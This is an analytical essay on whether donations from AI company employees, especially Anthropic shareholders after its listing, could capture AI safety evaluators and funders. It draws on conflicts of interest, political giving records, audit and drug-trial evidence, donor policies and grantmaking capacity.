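The largest current funder has its own history with Anthropic. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most of Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants, was one of the company's first investors and attended its board meetings as a non-voting observer. In early 2025 he and Cari Tuna moved their stake, which was worth billions of dollars by the time of the listing, into a nonprofit so that they wouldn't personally profit from selling it. Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit, according to a *New York Times* article of 19 November quoted in Matrice Jacobine's *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (2026).

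The transfer goes further than the Anthropic founders' pledges, which they can revoke. But the couple may still have a charitable interest in Anthropic's success. If the nonprofit kept the shares and funds causes they support, those causes will benefit when Anthropic does well. Outsiders can't check this without knowing the nonprofit's name. Even so, on the day the shares began trading, Moskovitz said publicly that Anthropic and its rivals "should slow down and stop racing", which would cost a shareholder money. His case is at least as good evidence as Acton's that a financial stake need not decide someone's views, though he never worked at Anthropic and had no colleagues there to disappoint.

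Tallinn led Anthropic's first major funding round in 2021. He has said it concerned him that investing seemed to signal approval of the company, but that Anthropic would have raised the money without him. His other actions don't seem meant to protect his investment. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. He also relies on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommenders, so most of the people judging a grant didn't make the investment.

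Loyalty is a more serious problem for Coefficient than shares are. Holden Karnofsky, its co-founder, is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and has worked at Anthropic since 2025. He also sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, according to Fortune (2025). The seat came with a $30 million grant to OpenAI from Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called. When it announced the grant, Open Philanthropy disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and lived with her brother Dario, who worked at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions.

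Karnofsky no longer chooses Coefficient's grants, but some of the people who do used to work for him. Other Open Philanthropy staff have also had roles at Anthropic. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI policy grants, was on Anthropic's board until 2024, and Joe Carlsmith, who had studied AI risk for years, joined the company in late 2025. A Coefficient grantmaker considering a grant to one of Anthropic's harsher critics may be thinking about friends, a former boss and a possible future employer.

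None of this proves that Coefficient's judgement is biased, and accusations of motivated reasoning are easy to make. Transformer reports that critics accused Karnofsky of it after he argued for getting companies to do more to reduce risk in ways "that don't slow them down". Someone with no connection to Anthropic could hold that view because they think companies will refuse measures that do slow them down. Karnofsky's marriage and job are a reason to examine his argument carefully, but they don't prove it wrong.

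Selection affects current funders as well. Coefficient and early Anthropic both drew heavily on the effective altruism movement, whose members often knew one another before some went into grantmaking and others into building AI. A Coefficient grantmaker is therefore likely to make some of the same errors as an Anthropic engineer, though the grantmaker normally has no Anthropic shares and doesn't work there.

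This changes the earlier calculation about pooling donors' judgements, which assumed that the outsiders had no bias. With 16 donors of each kind and correlated noise within each group, an equal mix of outsiders and insiders had an expected squared error of 4.9. If the outsiders have a bias of 2 in the same direction as the insiders' 3, the mix's error rises to 8.9, which is still lower than 12.5 for the outsiders alone or 11.1 for the insiders alone. Adding a third group of 16 donors who are as noisy as the current funders, but have no bias towards the companies and whose errors are independent of the other groups', would bring the error back to 4.9.

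## Will insiders' money favour work that suits the companies?

A small bias in one donor does little harm. But if thousands of donors share it and fund the groups that are supposed to watch their employer, it could change what people across the whole field work on and are willing to publish.

People in effective altruism began debating this danger, which they call capture, in the spring of 2026. A body meant to check an industry is captured when it can no longer risk reaching findings that hurt the industry. An industry can cause this with bribes or threats, but the argument about AI safety doesn't depend on anyone behaving badly.

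### How sincere donors could capture their overseers

Effective altruists treated AI risk as a priority, so some of them went to work at AI companies. A few of those companies, above all Anthropic, became enormously valuable. Their staff will now give part of their new wealth to AI safety, often through advisers and funds that the same movement built. Some of the recipients test the companies' models or propose laws to govern them.

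Even when each donor picks the projects that seem best, donors who share an employer, a circle of friends and a source of news will often pick the same ones. Donors from Anthropic tend to see a group whose tests feed into the company's safety policy as useful and a group that wants the company to stop as mistaken, so few of them fund the second. After some years the testers have grown much faster than the critics, although nobody decided that they should. The testers have also come to depend on money from Anthropic shares to pay the staff they hired.

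Even people who find this argument convincing accept that its last step is the weakest, since a community isn't captured merely because it funds what it believes in. They answer that a group is captured once it can no longer publish findings that threaten its funders, whether or not it ever needs to. On this view, a research institute that depends on a drug company's money has a problem even if the drugs are good and the researchers are honest.

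It is hard to test for a capacity that nobody has used. It is more practical to ask how much money a group would lose by publishing something its donors hated. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an evaluator gets 60% of its budget in equal gifts from 30 Anthropic employees, and that each has a 20% chance of ending their donations after a report that embarrassed the company. The expected loss from publishing that report is 12% of the budget.

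If the donors decide separately, the evaluator can plan for a loss of about that size, and the chance that more than half of them leave is about one in 20,000. But if they all hear the same rebuttal at work and react together, the evaluator has a one in five chance of losing 60% of its budget at once. Few organisations could survive that, and a sensible director would consider it before publishing. Having many donors therefore protects a group only if they decide independently, which colleagues at one company are less likely to do than most donors.

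Depending on a single large funder carries the same risk, which already exists under current funding. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks progress in AI, lists all donations of $70,000 or more in *Funders*. About 96% of the roughly $50 million listed came from Coefficient Giving. There is no sign that Coefficient has used this to influence Epoch's findings, but the definition of capture doesn't require evidence of influence. A few dozen donors from Anthropic would make a group like Epoch less dependent on any one source, even if they tended to act together.

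### Predictions for 2031

A version of the argument posted online that spring predicted that over the next five years, money from Anthropic equity would grow to more than 40% of the funding of AI safety nonprofits. It also predicted that groups that have called for binding limits on the most advanced AI would grow more slowly than the field as a whole, and that METR would grow more slowly than evaluators closer to Anthropic unless governments or other donors outside the industry made up the difference. The argument fails if more than half of the funding comes from outside the industry and the field's findings lead to binding constraints on Anthropic.

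The 40% prediction could easily come true. If all other funding stayed at roughly $1.85 billion, the funder bulletin's forecast for 2026, Anthropic money would reach 40% of the total at about $1.2 billion a year. That is about 1% of the founders' pledges at the offer price, and about 0.5% of the $232 billion in equity that Anthropic's employees hold, by the estimate in NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). But reaching 40% would be weak evidence of capture, because it could happen even if all the money went to Anthropic's fiercest critics.

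The other predictions are more informative, though each has a second explanation. Groups that call for binding limits may grow slowly because lobbying isn't tax-deductible, and METR's refusal to take money from AI company employees could slow its growth. The thresholds also overlap. If Anthropic money made up 45% of the total and the rest came from outside the industry, the 40% prediction would be right, but the funding half of the test for failure would also be met.

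A more revealing test would be to follow groups that published something damaging about Anthropic and see whether they lost more insider donors over the next year than similar groups that hadn't. Outsiders would struggle to do this, because many gifts will come from donor-advised funds, which can hide the donor's name. The recipients would usually know who their donors are, and could publish the figures.

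### Would campaigns for a pause lose out?

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller, who wants to stop the development of superintelligence, expects the new money to squeeze out people who think as he does. He thinks donors from Anthropic will assume that researchers can solve alignment, perhaps within a few years, given enough money and talent. He also expects them to assume that building more capable models helps, and that technical research reduces the danger more than laws, treaties or protest do. If these assumptions are wrong, Miller thinks the money could do active harm, because large numbers of well-paid safety researchers would reassure politicians and the public that the companies had the danger under control.

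Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has a similar complaint about current funders. According to Transformer, she has publicly accused Coefficient of not funding her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Transformer also thinks it reasonable to suspect that little of the Anthropic money will reach PauseAI. (It expects just as little to reach groups that want less regulation and faster development.)

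Elmore's complaint makes insider donors look less different from current funders. If Coefficient already declines to pay for pause campaigns, new donors can't take much money away from those campaigns. But by funding other work, they could still make the campaigns a smaller share of the field. A group that keeps spending $2 million a year while the rest of the field doubles in size will find it harder to hire people and get people to listen.

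A refusal to fund a campaign also doesn't reveal the funder's motive. The funder might want to protect Anthropic, or might think that protests won't bring about a halt and could make moderate laws harder to pass.

Holden Karnofsky's case for measures that reduce risk without slowing companies down depends on what companies will agree to. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one such measure would cut the risk by a tenth and has a 60% chance of being widely adopted, so its expected benefit is a 6% cut. A law that would halve the risk but has only a 5% chance of passing has an expected benefit of 2.5%, and would be the better bet only if its chance of passing were above 12%. Miller and Karnofsky could agree completely about how dangerous AI is and still back different work because they disagree about what politics can achieve. Working at an AI company does little to help donors judge who is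 right about that.

Others answer the capture argument by saying that thousands of employees won't all think alike, and there is some evidence for this. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had fired the week before, wrote in an open letter to its safety committees (*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*) that 394 of the company's employees had signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. They also described former colleagues as afraid to speak since the dismissals, so the range of opinion inside the company may be wider than it looks from outside. But pacing is a much milder demand than a halt, and Dario Amodei has called for it too. The petition is good evidence that many insiders would fund work on slowing down, but weak evidence that they would fund PauseAI.

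The rules for donations may affect where the money goes more than donors' opinions do. An unpledged share given to a 501(c)(4) that lobbies for strict laws brings neither Anthropic's match nor a tax deduction. An unbiased, long-serving employee whose charitable pledges are matched three to one would have to think lobbying more than four times as valuable per dollar to choose it. Charities can still do unlimited public education, so the rules disadvantage lobbying groups rather than everyone who wants a pause.

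### What insiders have paid for so far

Insiders' political giving is the best documented, because US campaigns and political committees must name their larger donors, while charities usually don't have to. Much of the recent money concerns two candidates for Congress: Alex Bores, the main author of New York's AI safety law, and Scott Wiener, who led the effort to pass California's. The rest has gone mainly to super PACs, which may spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

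Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, went through federal filings from January 2025 to June 2026. The table combines some of its figures.

| Donors | Amount | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | $1 million | Public First, which backs candidates who support AI safeguards |
| Five other Anthropic staff | $2.2 million | Public First |
| Daniel Ziegler, an Anthropic researcher | $790,000 | Dream NYC, which backed Bores |
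| Anthropic staff, direct gifts | about $454,000 | The Bores and Wiener campaigns |
| OpenAI staff | $584,000 | Bores, Wiener and two groups that backed Bores |
| Google DeepMind staff | about $269,000 | Public First and Wiener |
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna | $50 million | Leading the Future, which opposes strict AI regulation, and MAGA Inc., which supports Donald Trump |

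Some of these figures are uncertain. *Anthropic staff gave a super PAC millions* (The Stochastic Parrot, 2026), an automated comparison of news coverage, found that outlets disagreed on whether four employees had given Public First $1.26 million or five had given $2.2 million.

The insiders in the table other than the Brockmans gave a total of about $5.3 million to the side that favours regulation. The Brockmans gave more than nine times as much to the other two groups. MAGA Inc. has many purposes besides AI policy, but the couple's gift to Leading the Future alone was about $25 million. Most of the money therefore came from one couple who opposed regulation, even though most of the insiders who gave supported it. Charitable giving could turn out just as concentrated among a few donors, because seven founders hold so much of Anthropic's pledged stock.

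Not all of the founders' political gifts go to groups concerned with safety. Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, gave $250,000 to a Republican super PAC (Shultz, 2026, *Anthropic Co-Founder Tom Brown Made More Donations to Conservative Causes*). Shultz notes that Brown's gifts to Republicans began while Anthropic was trying to improve its relations with the Trump administration. But Brown may simply be a Republican, as a newspaper profile described him.

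Defenders of insider money often point to Anthropic's own $40 million for Public First Action, half of which it had given by March 2026. This is decent evidence that the company and its staff aren't trying to escape regulation altogether, since a company that wanted to would have funded something like Leading the Future. But Anthropic employees who give to Public First are supporting the same kind of law as their employer, so their gifts don't show what they would do if they disagreed with the company's policy.

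OpenAI's staff provide a better test. They gave to Wiener although their company's leaders had publicly opposed an earlier AI safety bill of his, and to Bores while a committee tied to Leading the Future was spending $6 million against him. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) describes internal messages in which employees also pressed Brockman directly. Brockman then dropped a planned second gift of $25 million to Leading the Future, partly because of the revolt, according to *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026). That gift would have been more than 40 times the total of the employees' own donations.

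AI company employees who donate to political campaigns are a small and unusual group. Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms* reports that Anthropic employees had made 302 direct gifts to campaigns, worth more than $880,000, by the end of March 2026. At the reported average of just over $12,500 per donor, about 70 people gave. Many of the largest donors at OpenAI appeared to work on safety. The thousands of colleagues who gave nothing to politics will control much of the charitable money, and their views are unknown.

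None of the recipients in the table campaigns for a halt to AI development, so the record gives no reason to think Miller and Elmore are wrong about their own cause. But it is evidence against the broader claim that insiders will fund only work their employers like.

Accepting insider money can also damage a group's reputation, whether or not it changes the group's views. Brad Carson, who runs Public First, told Fortune (2026) that the group was not a tool of Anthropic and pointed to $30 million it had raised from nongovernmental organisations. Bores's opponents used Public First's support for him to portray him as beholden to billionaires. An evaluator that depends on people trusting its verdicts has more to lose from such accusations than a campaign group does.

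### Evidence from drug trials and pollution audits

Nobody has measured whether AI safety groups soften their findings to please donors. Much more evidence comes from medicine, where companies often pay for studies of their own products.

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) is a review for Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence. It covers 75 papers that compared manufacturer-sponsored drug and device studies with studies that had other funding. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If half of the other studies were favourable on each measure, about 64% of sponsored studies would have favourable results and 67% would have favourable conclusions.

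Careless research doesn't seem to explain the gap. Sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most of the standard checks for bias, and better at hiding from patients and doctors who had received which treatment. But a company can influence the result in ways these checks miss, such as by testing its drug against a weak alternative. Interpretation matters too, because sponsored studies' conclusions matched their own results less often. Part of the gap could be innocent, if companies mostly pay for large trials of drugs that already look promising.

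An AI evaluator could go wrong in the same way. It might run every test honestly but choose tests that the newest models are likely to pass, or describe a worrying result in mild language. Still, employees' donations should have a smaller effect than company funding has in medicine, because a drug company often designs the trial and controls the data, while an engineer who gives $50,000 to an evaluator does neither.

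An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested whether changing who pays auditors makes them more honest. Gujarat requires many factories to have an outside auditor measure their pollution each year, and each factory normally picks and pays its own. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit. They recorded 7% of factories as breaking the limit for particles in the air, when the true figure was 59%.

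The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new system for two years. These plants were assigned auditors at random instead of choosing their own. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements. Other inspectors repeated some of the measurements without warning, and in the second year the auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

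Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Some were also auditing other plants under the old system at the same time, and they were more honest only where the new rules applied, so the incentives mattered more than the auditors' characters. Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters cut theirs the most.

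Because the new rules came as a package, the experiment can't show exactly how much each one contributed, but it is fairly clear why they would work together. Random assignment and central payment meant that an auditor no longer lost business by reporting bad news. A lazy auditor could still have invented numbers under those two rules alone, but the repeat measurements and the payment for accuracy gave auditors a reason to do the work properly.

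Ordinary donations to an AI evaluator have few of these protections. A donor who dislikes a report can stop giving, much as a factory could dismiss its auditor. A pooled fund would remove most of that threat if it made fixed grants for several years and donors couldn't withdraw their money. Checking an evaluator's work by repeating its measurements is harder, because few outsiders have enough access to a company's internal models. Gujarat's regulator could also punish plants that broke the limit, whereas an honest report about an AI model will change much less if no law obliges the company to act on it.

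### Which donations recipients accept

Some groups protect themselves by refusing certain donors, and METR's rule has become much stricter. Barnes, METR's founder, once wrote that it was open to gifts from individual employees of AI companies, provided they weren't senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR had already tightened the rule when it described it to Transformer in March 2026. METR's *Why donate?* now says that it "cannot accept donations made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees".

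The phrase "at the direction of" covers an engineer who asks a donor-advised fund to send the money. The wording doesn't mention former employees, although someone who has left Anthropic may still own a lot of its stock. It is also unclear how the rule applies to an employee's general gift to a pooled fund that later supports METR. METR lists funds run by Longview among its supporters.

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer, takes no money from companies that develop frontier AI and says it does not "currently" accept personal donations from their employees. It also turns down anonymous gifts above $10,000, which makes the rule harder to get around.

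Epoch AI, by contrast, accepts paid work from AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. Before taking on a project, it asks whether it will have full editorial control and whether the work will be public, and it promises to disclose sponsorship and data agreements with industry. It also invests some of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks, reasoning that the gains will come when its work matters most. Jaan Tallinn gives a similar reason for keeping his AI shares. The objection to his holdings also applies to Epoch, which has a financial interest in the industry it reports on.

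Other groups think evaluators should charge for their services, as accountants do. In *We are committed to transparency*, FAR AI, a safety research nonprofit, says it asks AI companies to pay market rates where practical so that charity doesn't subsidise them. Apollo Research also argues for fair payment in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). Charging companies saves donors money, but it brings back the arrangement that failed in Gujarat unless someone other than the company chooses the evaluator. Transformer found that, as of March 2026, FAR AI, the Center for AI Safety and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had no published policy on donations from AI company employees.

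The issue is pressing for Anthropic because its safety policy recommends outside reviews by organisations with no financial interest in the company. Karnofsky, who led work on the policy, has noted that employees "could be a major source of donations" for nonprofits that might do these reviews. An evaluator with many such donors might need Anthropic's share price to stay high even if it owns no shares itself.

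METR refuses money from the companies' employees, but it still depends on the companies for access to their models and large amounts of free computing. Anthropic can't cut METR's budget after a harsh report, but it could be less helpful next time. Of the two problems with auditing in Gujarat, METR has dealt with who pays the auditor, but the company still has a large say in who the auditor is. Still, METR's dependence on access hasn't stopped it from publishing a harsh review of Anthropic's risk report.

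Coefficient Giving's conflict-of-interest rules forbid staff to trade shares in companies on a restricted list. This prevents grantmakers from profiting privately, but the rules on trading don't address their friendships or where the grant money comes from.

METR can keep its rule because it has many other supporters, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and Britain's AI Security Institute. People who answer the capture argument by pointing to governments and older foundations can cite these supporters. A new evaluator with three employees and no reputation has a much harder choice. If it refuses insiders' money, it may depend entirely on Coefficient or never open. If it accepts, it can limit the risk by capping the share of its budget that comes from any one company's staff. With a 20% cap, it would keep at least four fifths of its income even if every donor from Anthropic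 left at once.

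## Can inexperienced donors give well, or borrow the skill?

A donor could understand AI better than any current funder, have no bias towards AI companies, and still waste most of their money. Choosing grants takes skills that engineers rarely practise, and a new donor who lacks them has to either give without them or rely on someone who has them.

### What grantmakers do

Suppose an Anthropic engineer wants to pay for outside research into why AI models hide their reasoning. The engineer can tell whether a proposed experiment makes sense, but first has to find someone to run it. This is hard for a newcomer because most opportunities circulate in private emails and Slack channels, according to *We're building grantmaking.ai*, the announcement of a shared tool for AI safety funders.

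If the engineer finds a promising researcher, they need to ask people who have worked with that researcher what went wrong as well as what went well. Someone who does brilliant experiments alone may be a poor choice to manage a team of ten.

The right grant size depends partly on what other funders are doing. A group that asks for $2 million may have just won $5 million from Coefficient Giving, and other donors may not have heard yet. A year later, somebody has to find out what the money achieved and decide whether to renew the grant.

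*What's wrong with grantmaking*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, divides the work behind an application into three jobs: working out what the field needs, designing a project to meet that need, and finding someone to carry it out. In technical research, an insider could be very good at the first two, but training AI models doesn't make a person better at finding someone to carry out the project.

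Kat Rosqueta, who directs the University of Pennsylvania's Center for High Impact Philanthropy, told Transformer that people who have worked very hard in one part of the tech industry have usually had little time to understand the problems their communities face. She calls this an "ignorance gap". Her point applies most strongly to causes such as homelessness or malaria. An Anthropic engineer already knows a lot about AI risk, so the gap there is mostly in knowledge of the organisations that work on it.

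David Callahan, who founded the news site Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that very rich people tend to give little or nothing at first, because they are busy and need time to decide what to do with so much money. He expects Anthropic's founders to honour their pledges eventually. Donor-advised funds make it easy to delay, and more than a third of those in the US make no grants in any given year.

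### MacKenzie Scott's gifts

MacKenzie Scott, whose fortune consists largely of Amazon shares, is the best evidence that a newcomer can give quickly and well. She began giving very large sums in 2020, and within five years had given more than $19 billion to over 2,000 organisations. Most of the gifts surprised their recipients, who could spend the money however and whenever they liked and had to report little or nothing back.

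This vetting seemed light to recipients, but Scott's advisers did a lot of checking in private. According to Inside Philanthropy's *With $4.2 Billion in COVID-Relief Grants, MacKenzie Scott Cements Her Place* (2020), they looked at 6,490 organisations that year and narrowed them down to 822. Scott then put 438 of those on hold because the evidence of impact was too thin, the managers were unproven or a question, such as how the organisation treated its staff, needed more investigation. The other 384 got the money, about one in 17 of the original group.

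*Breaking the Mold* (Smith Arrillaga, Buteau and colleagues, 2025) reports the last part of a three-year study by the Center for Effective Philanthropy, which advises funders, and draws on a survey of 813 recipients. The median gift was $5 million, or 77% of the organisation's budget for the previous year. Only 2% of recipients reported a major problem with the gift, although many foundation leaders worry that gifts of this size will overwhelm a charity or leave it unable to pay its bills when the money runs out. Only 7% expected a lot of difficulty covering the continuing costs of what the gift had paid for.

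Tax filings also support this. Two years after the gift, recipients had enough in reserve to cover about twice as many months of expenses as similar charities that Scott hadn't funded. Their spending had grown by nearly 50%, compared with about 25% for the others.

So the feared disasters mostly didn't happen, but it is much less clear how much good the gifts did. An organisation that receives $5 million will naturally have more in the bank and spend more. Of the recipients, 70% said the gift had significantly strengthened their ability to achieve their mission, but 32% were collecting no information about its effect on the people they serve, and 2% were running a randomised trial. Only 43% of invited organisations replied, and charities hoping for another gift have little reason to criticise the last one. The Center for Effective Philanthropy has received $10 million from Scott, though other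 donors paid for the study.

An insider donor could copy Scott's method, but it would only partly work in AI safety. Scott's team looked for stable finances, several years of results and experienced leaders, and the median recipient in the survey had 50 staff. AI safety has few organisations like that, and current funders already support most of them. A donor who wants to fill funding gaps will often have to back a new group with no track record to check.

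### Mark Zuckerberg and Newark's schools

Mark Zuckerberg's first very large gift was more ambitious. In September 2010 he went on Oprah Winfrey's show with the mayor of Newark and the governor of New Jersey to announce $100 million for the city's schools. Other donors matched it. The money helped pay for reforms that included a new teachers' contract, new head teachers, school closures and a single application form for nearly all the city's schools.

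*School District Reform in Newark* (Chin, Kane and colleagues, 2019) compared Newark pupils' yearly progress with that of similar pupils elsewhere in New Jersey. The table shows how that difference changed from the two years before the reforms, in standard deviations of test scores.

| School year ending | Maths | English |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | −0.05 | −0.02 |
| 2013 | −0.08 | −0.03 |
| 2014 | −0.04 | −0.07 |
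| 2015 | +0.05 | +0.04 |
| 2016 | −0.04 | +0.07 |

Results got worse for three years, perhaps because the reforms were so disruptive. By 2016 pupils had made a clear gain in English, with no statistically significant change in maths. The English gain would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd, which is small for one child but large for a whole school district.

About 61% of the gain in English came from pupils moving to better schools. Newark's charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run, were already among the most effective in the country before Zuckerberg's gift, and their share of pupils rose from 14% to 28%. By 2016, pupils in both charter and ordinary schools were making less progress in maths than before the reforms. The city's average held roughly steady only because more pupils were in charters.

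These results are better than the popular story of a naive billionaire throwing away $100 million suggests, but they aren't a triumph. It is also hard to say how much of the change the gift caused, since the $200 million was only about 4% of the district's budget over the five years. New Jersey introduced a new test in 2015 that matched a curriculum Newark had adopted early, which may have inflated the later scores. Zuckerberg's own foundation also funded the study. In a review of two earlier versions, Weber and Baker note that the researchers acknowledged the funding but didn't disclose the amount.

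Nobody knows what an experienced education funder would have achieved with the same money. But most of the gift's measurable benefit came from helping more pupils attend schools that already worked well, which a newcomer can often identify from existing results. Improving the existing schools proved much harder, and trying to change how governments regulate AI is closer to that task.

### Fast grants at the Future Fund

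Regranting is another way for inexperienced people to give money away. The FTX Future Fund, set up with money from a cryptocurrency exchange, tried it on a large scale in 2022. It gave more than 100 regrantors budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars each. The regrantors proposed grants, and the fund's staff checked each proposal mainly for conflicts of interest and possible harm, usually within 72 hours.

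In June, the FTX Future Fund (2022) wrote that regranting was the funding method it was most excited about. Regrantors had made 168 grants and investments worth about $31 million, and the staff wouldn't otherwise have known about most of these opportunities. One regrantor found a law student's paper on biological weapons and recommended a grant. The fund approved it within 24 hours, in time for the student to choose biosecurity over a job at a law firm.

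The fund was less impressed by its open call for applications, which took over twice as much staff time per dollar as regranting. It funded 69 of more than 1,700 proposals, and few of the startup founders it had hoped to attract applied.

This is weak evidence that the grants were good, because the staff were judging their own programme less than four months after launch, before most projects could have produced much. By the update's estimate, the staff would probably have been happy to make about 80% of the regrants by value without deferring to the regrantor. The regrantors' judgement therefore decided only about $6 million of the $31 million. Their main contribution was to find people, which a well-connected engineer could do without being good at the rest of grantmaking.

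More than half of the regrantors had made no grants by then, even though they had money to give and someone else to do the paperwork. This supports Callahan's point about busy people.

### Coefficient Giving's record

Experienced funders have weaknesses too. Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team increased its grants from $40 million in 2024 to over $140 million in 2025, when it had three grant investigators. That is about $47 million per investigator, or roughly $200,000 per investigator each working day. Its staff say the impact per dollar stayed about the same.

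If they are right, Coefficient did not get round to making at least $100 million of good grants in 2024. It partly blames its slow spending on difficulty hiring senior people. However, nobody outside Coefficient has measured the impact of either year's grants, and a team that had become less careful as it grew busier might not have noticed.

Coefficient has asked other funders to correct its blind spots, some of which are well known. By January 2025, Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of its money, had stopped funding work on whether digital minds could be sentient and many Republican-leaning think tanks. It had also stopped funding groups such as LessWrong and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which are associated with the rationalist community, a movement that did much of the early work on AI risk. The same was true of many think tanks outside the US, because they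 didn't want to seem influenced by an American funder. As a private foundation, Good Ventures also can't pay for political campaigns and can do very little to support lobbying.

There may be good reasons for each of these decisions. But in 2025 Coefficient Giving said it could typically offer other donors grants two to five times as cost-effective as the last dollar Good Ventures spends on AI safety. Good Ventures has chosen not to make some of these grants. Others go to groups that want less than half of their money from any single source. If a group won't let Good Ventures supply more than half of its budget, another donor's $1 million allows Good Ventures to add $1 million more.

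Coefficient is looking for clients, so the estimate of two to five times may be too high. But if it is roughly right, a new donor could do better than Good Ventures without being better informed. Any donor willing to fund a good conservative think tank can do so without inside knowledge of AI models. Donors who made their fortunes at Anthropic won't be able to fill every gap, since a European group that avoids American foundations may be just as wary of money from an American AI company.

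Critics also say that the major AI safety funders judge most policy applications informally, without written criteria, and that few of their staff have worked in politics. Insider donors are unlikely to supply that experience.

### Too few grantmakers

A Coefficient grantmaker has estimated that only 30 to 60 people in the world seriously evaluate AI safety grants. The funder bulletin lists about 140 staff, but that count presumably includes managers and support staff, and some funders have been hiring since the estimate.

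If the bulletin's forecast of $1.85 billion for 2026 is right, each of those 30 to 60 people would be responsible for $31 million to $62 million a year. If insider donors added 1% of what Anthropic's founders have pledged, that would rise to $50 million to $99 million. Coefficient says it routinely hires fewer people in a round than it planned to, and that the grants the missing hires would have made are usually delayed by another year.

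A part-time evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund has questioned whether the shortage can be so serious. He named five well-known organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, that he thought could each use another $10 million well, and it doesn't take long to decide to fund them. A Coefficient grantmaker replied that such groups may want money from other funders, have outgrown a recent grant, or be waiting in a queue. In some cases, Coefficient also thinks the extra money would do too little good.

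Both could be right. A new donor can give more to an established group quickly and without much experience. The shortage is worse for projects that don't exist yet. Coefficient says creating one takes far more staff time per dollar than answering applications or renewing grants, and it expects its new staff to spend much of their time on this work.

Experience may matter less than the job advertisements suggest. Coefficient says that several grantmakers it hired straight from university or graduate school moved a lot of money and helped set strategy within 18 months. But they had experienced colleagues to learn from, unlike a donor working alone.

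Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, doubts that grantmaking should be a full-time profession. In a conversation published by Austin Chen, who runs an incubator for AI safety software, Habryka said that professional grantmakers suffer because they don't experience the work they fund. He thinks Coefficient used to avoid this problem because many of its staff also published their own research. This is an argument for having engineers choose grants part-time, as Evan Hubinger and Neel Nanda have done. However, Habryka has built a platform that competes with professional grantmakers, which may bias his view.

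### Borrowing someone else's judgement

Most insider donors will probably ask an adviser such as Longview Philanthropy or Coefficient Giving for help. If they join a pooled fund, the adviser's staff choose the grants. For larger donors, Coefficient will instead draw up a personal list of recommended grants every quarter or year, and the donor can turn down any of them.

A donor who can't judge grants may not be able to judge advisers either. Habryka told Chen that rich people often rely on a family office or an old friend because they can't tell which stranger to trust with a fortune. He criticised Longview for depending on close relationships with its donors. GiveWell, by contrast, originally won donors over by publishing its reasoning for them to check. One of Longview's funds looks for projects whose value is easy to explain to many kinds of donor, which tends to exclude politically sensitive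 work.

Habryka designed his platform, Lightcone Commons, so that donors would need less trust. It uses a method he helped develop for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Organisations apply, and evaluators read the applications and rank them. An evaluator gives the first dollars to whichever project would do the most good with them. As a project gets more money, each extra dollar usually achieves less, so the evaluator eventually prefers to fund the next project on the list.

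Donors then rank the evaluators in the same way. A donor might send the first $300,000 through the evaluator they trust most and split the rest between two others. Donors can also rank projects directly or bring in their own evaluator.

The software then calculates how much each donor pays. Suppose an engineer with $1 million follows an evaluator who thinks a project should get up to $250,000. Another donor, with $4 million, wants to give the same project up to $200,000. They share the first $200,000 in proportion to their budgets, so the engineer pays $40,000 and the other donor pays $160,000. The engineer also pays the last $50,000, for a total of $90,000, which leaves $910,000 for the next projects on the evaluator's list. Evaluators therefore need to rank more projects than their followers could fund alone.

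Before committing, donors can see which grants would result if they gave $1 million, $2 million or nothing, and they can read most of the evaluators' reasoning. This helps prevent evaluators from cheating by ranking a good project low in the hope that others will pay for it, because a donor who notices can move their money to another evaluator. Once everyone has approved the final list, donors have two months to pay, and the platform bars anyone who doesn't.

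Habryka suggests that donors spend about ten hours choosing evaluators, or about 50 if they want to pick projects themselves. Evaluators receive 2% of the money they direct and the platform takes 3%, so a donor who gives $1 million pays $50,000 in fees. The evaluators' fee could distort their advice a little, because it rewards them for attracting donors rather than for being right, and an evaluator who thinks donors should wait a year earns nothing.

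The platform plans a round of grants every three months. Its first round relied heavily on people already involved in AI safety funding. Besides Tallinn and Moskovitz, the funders included the Long-Term Future Fund, and one of the evaluators was Zvi Mowshowitz, who has taken part in four of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's rounds. Some applications also came from existing funders. Moskovitz's involvement is still a change, because Habryka's team runs both the platform and LessWrong, which Good Ventures had stopped funding.

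### What delegation does to inside knowledge

When a donor from Anthropic lets Coefficient choose a grant, the choice rests almost entirely on what Coefficient knows, because confidentiality prevents the donor from sharing most of their inside knowledge.

In the earlier example where both groups leaned towards the companies, current funders alone had an expected squared error of 12.5, and an equal mix of current funders and insiders had 8.9. If the insiders all copy current funders, the error stays at 12.5 no matter how many new donors arrive.

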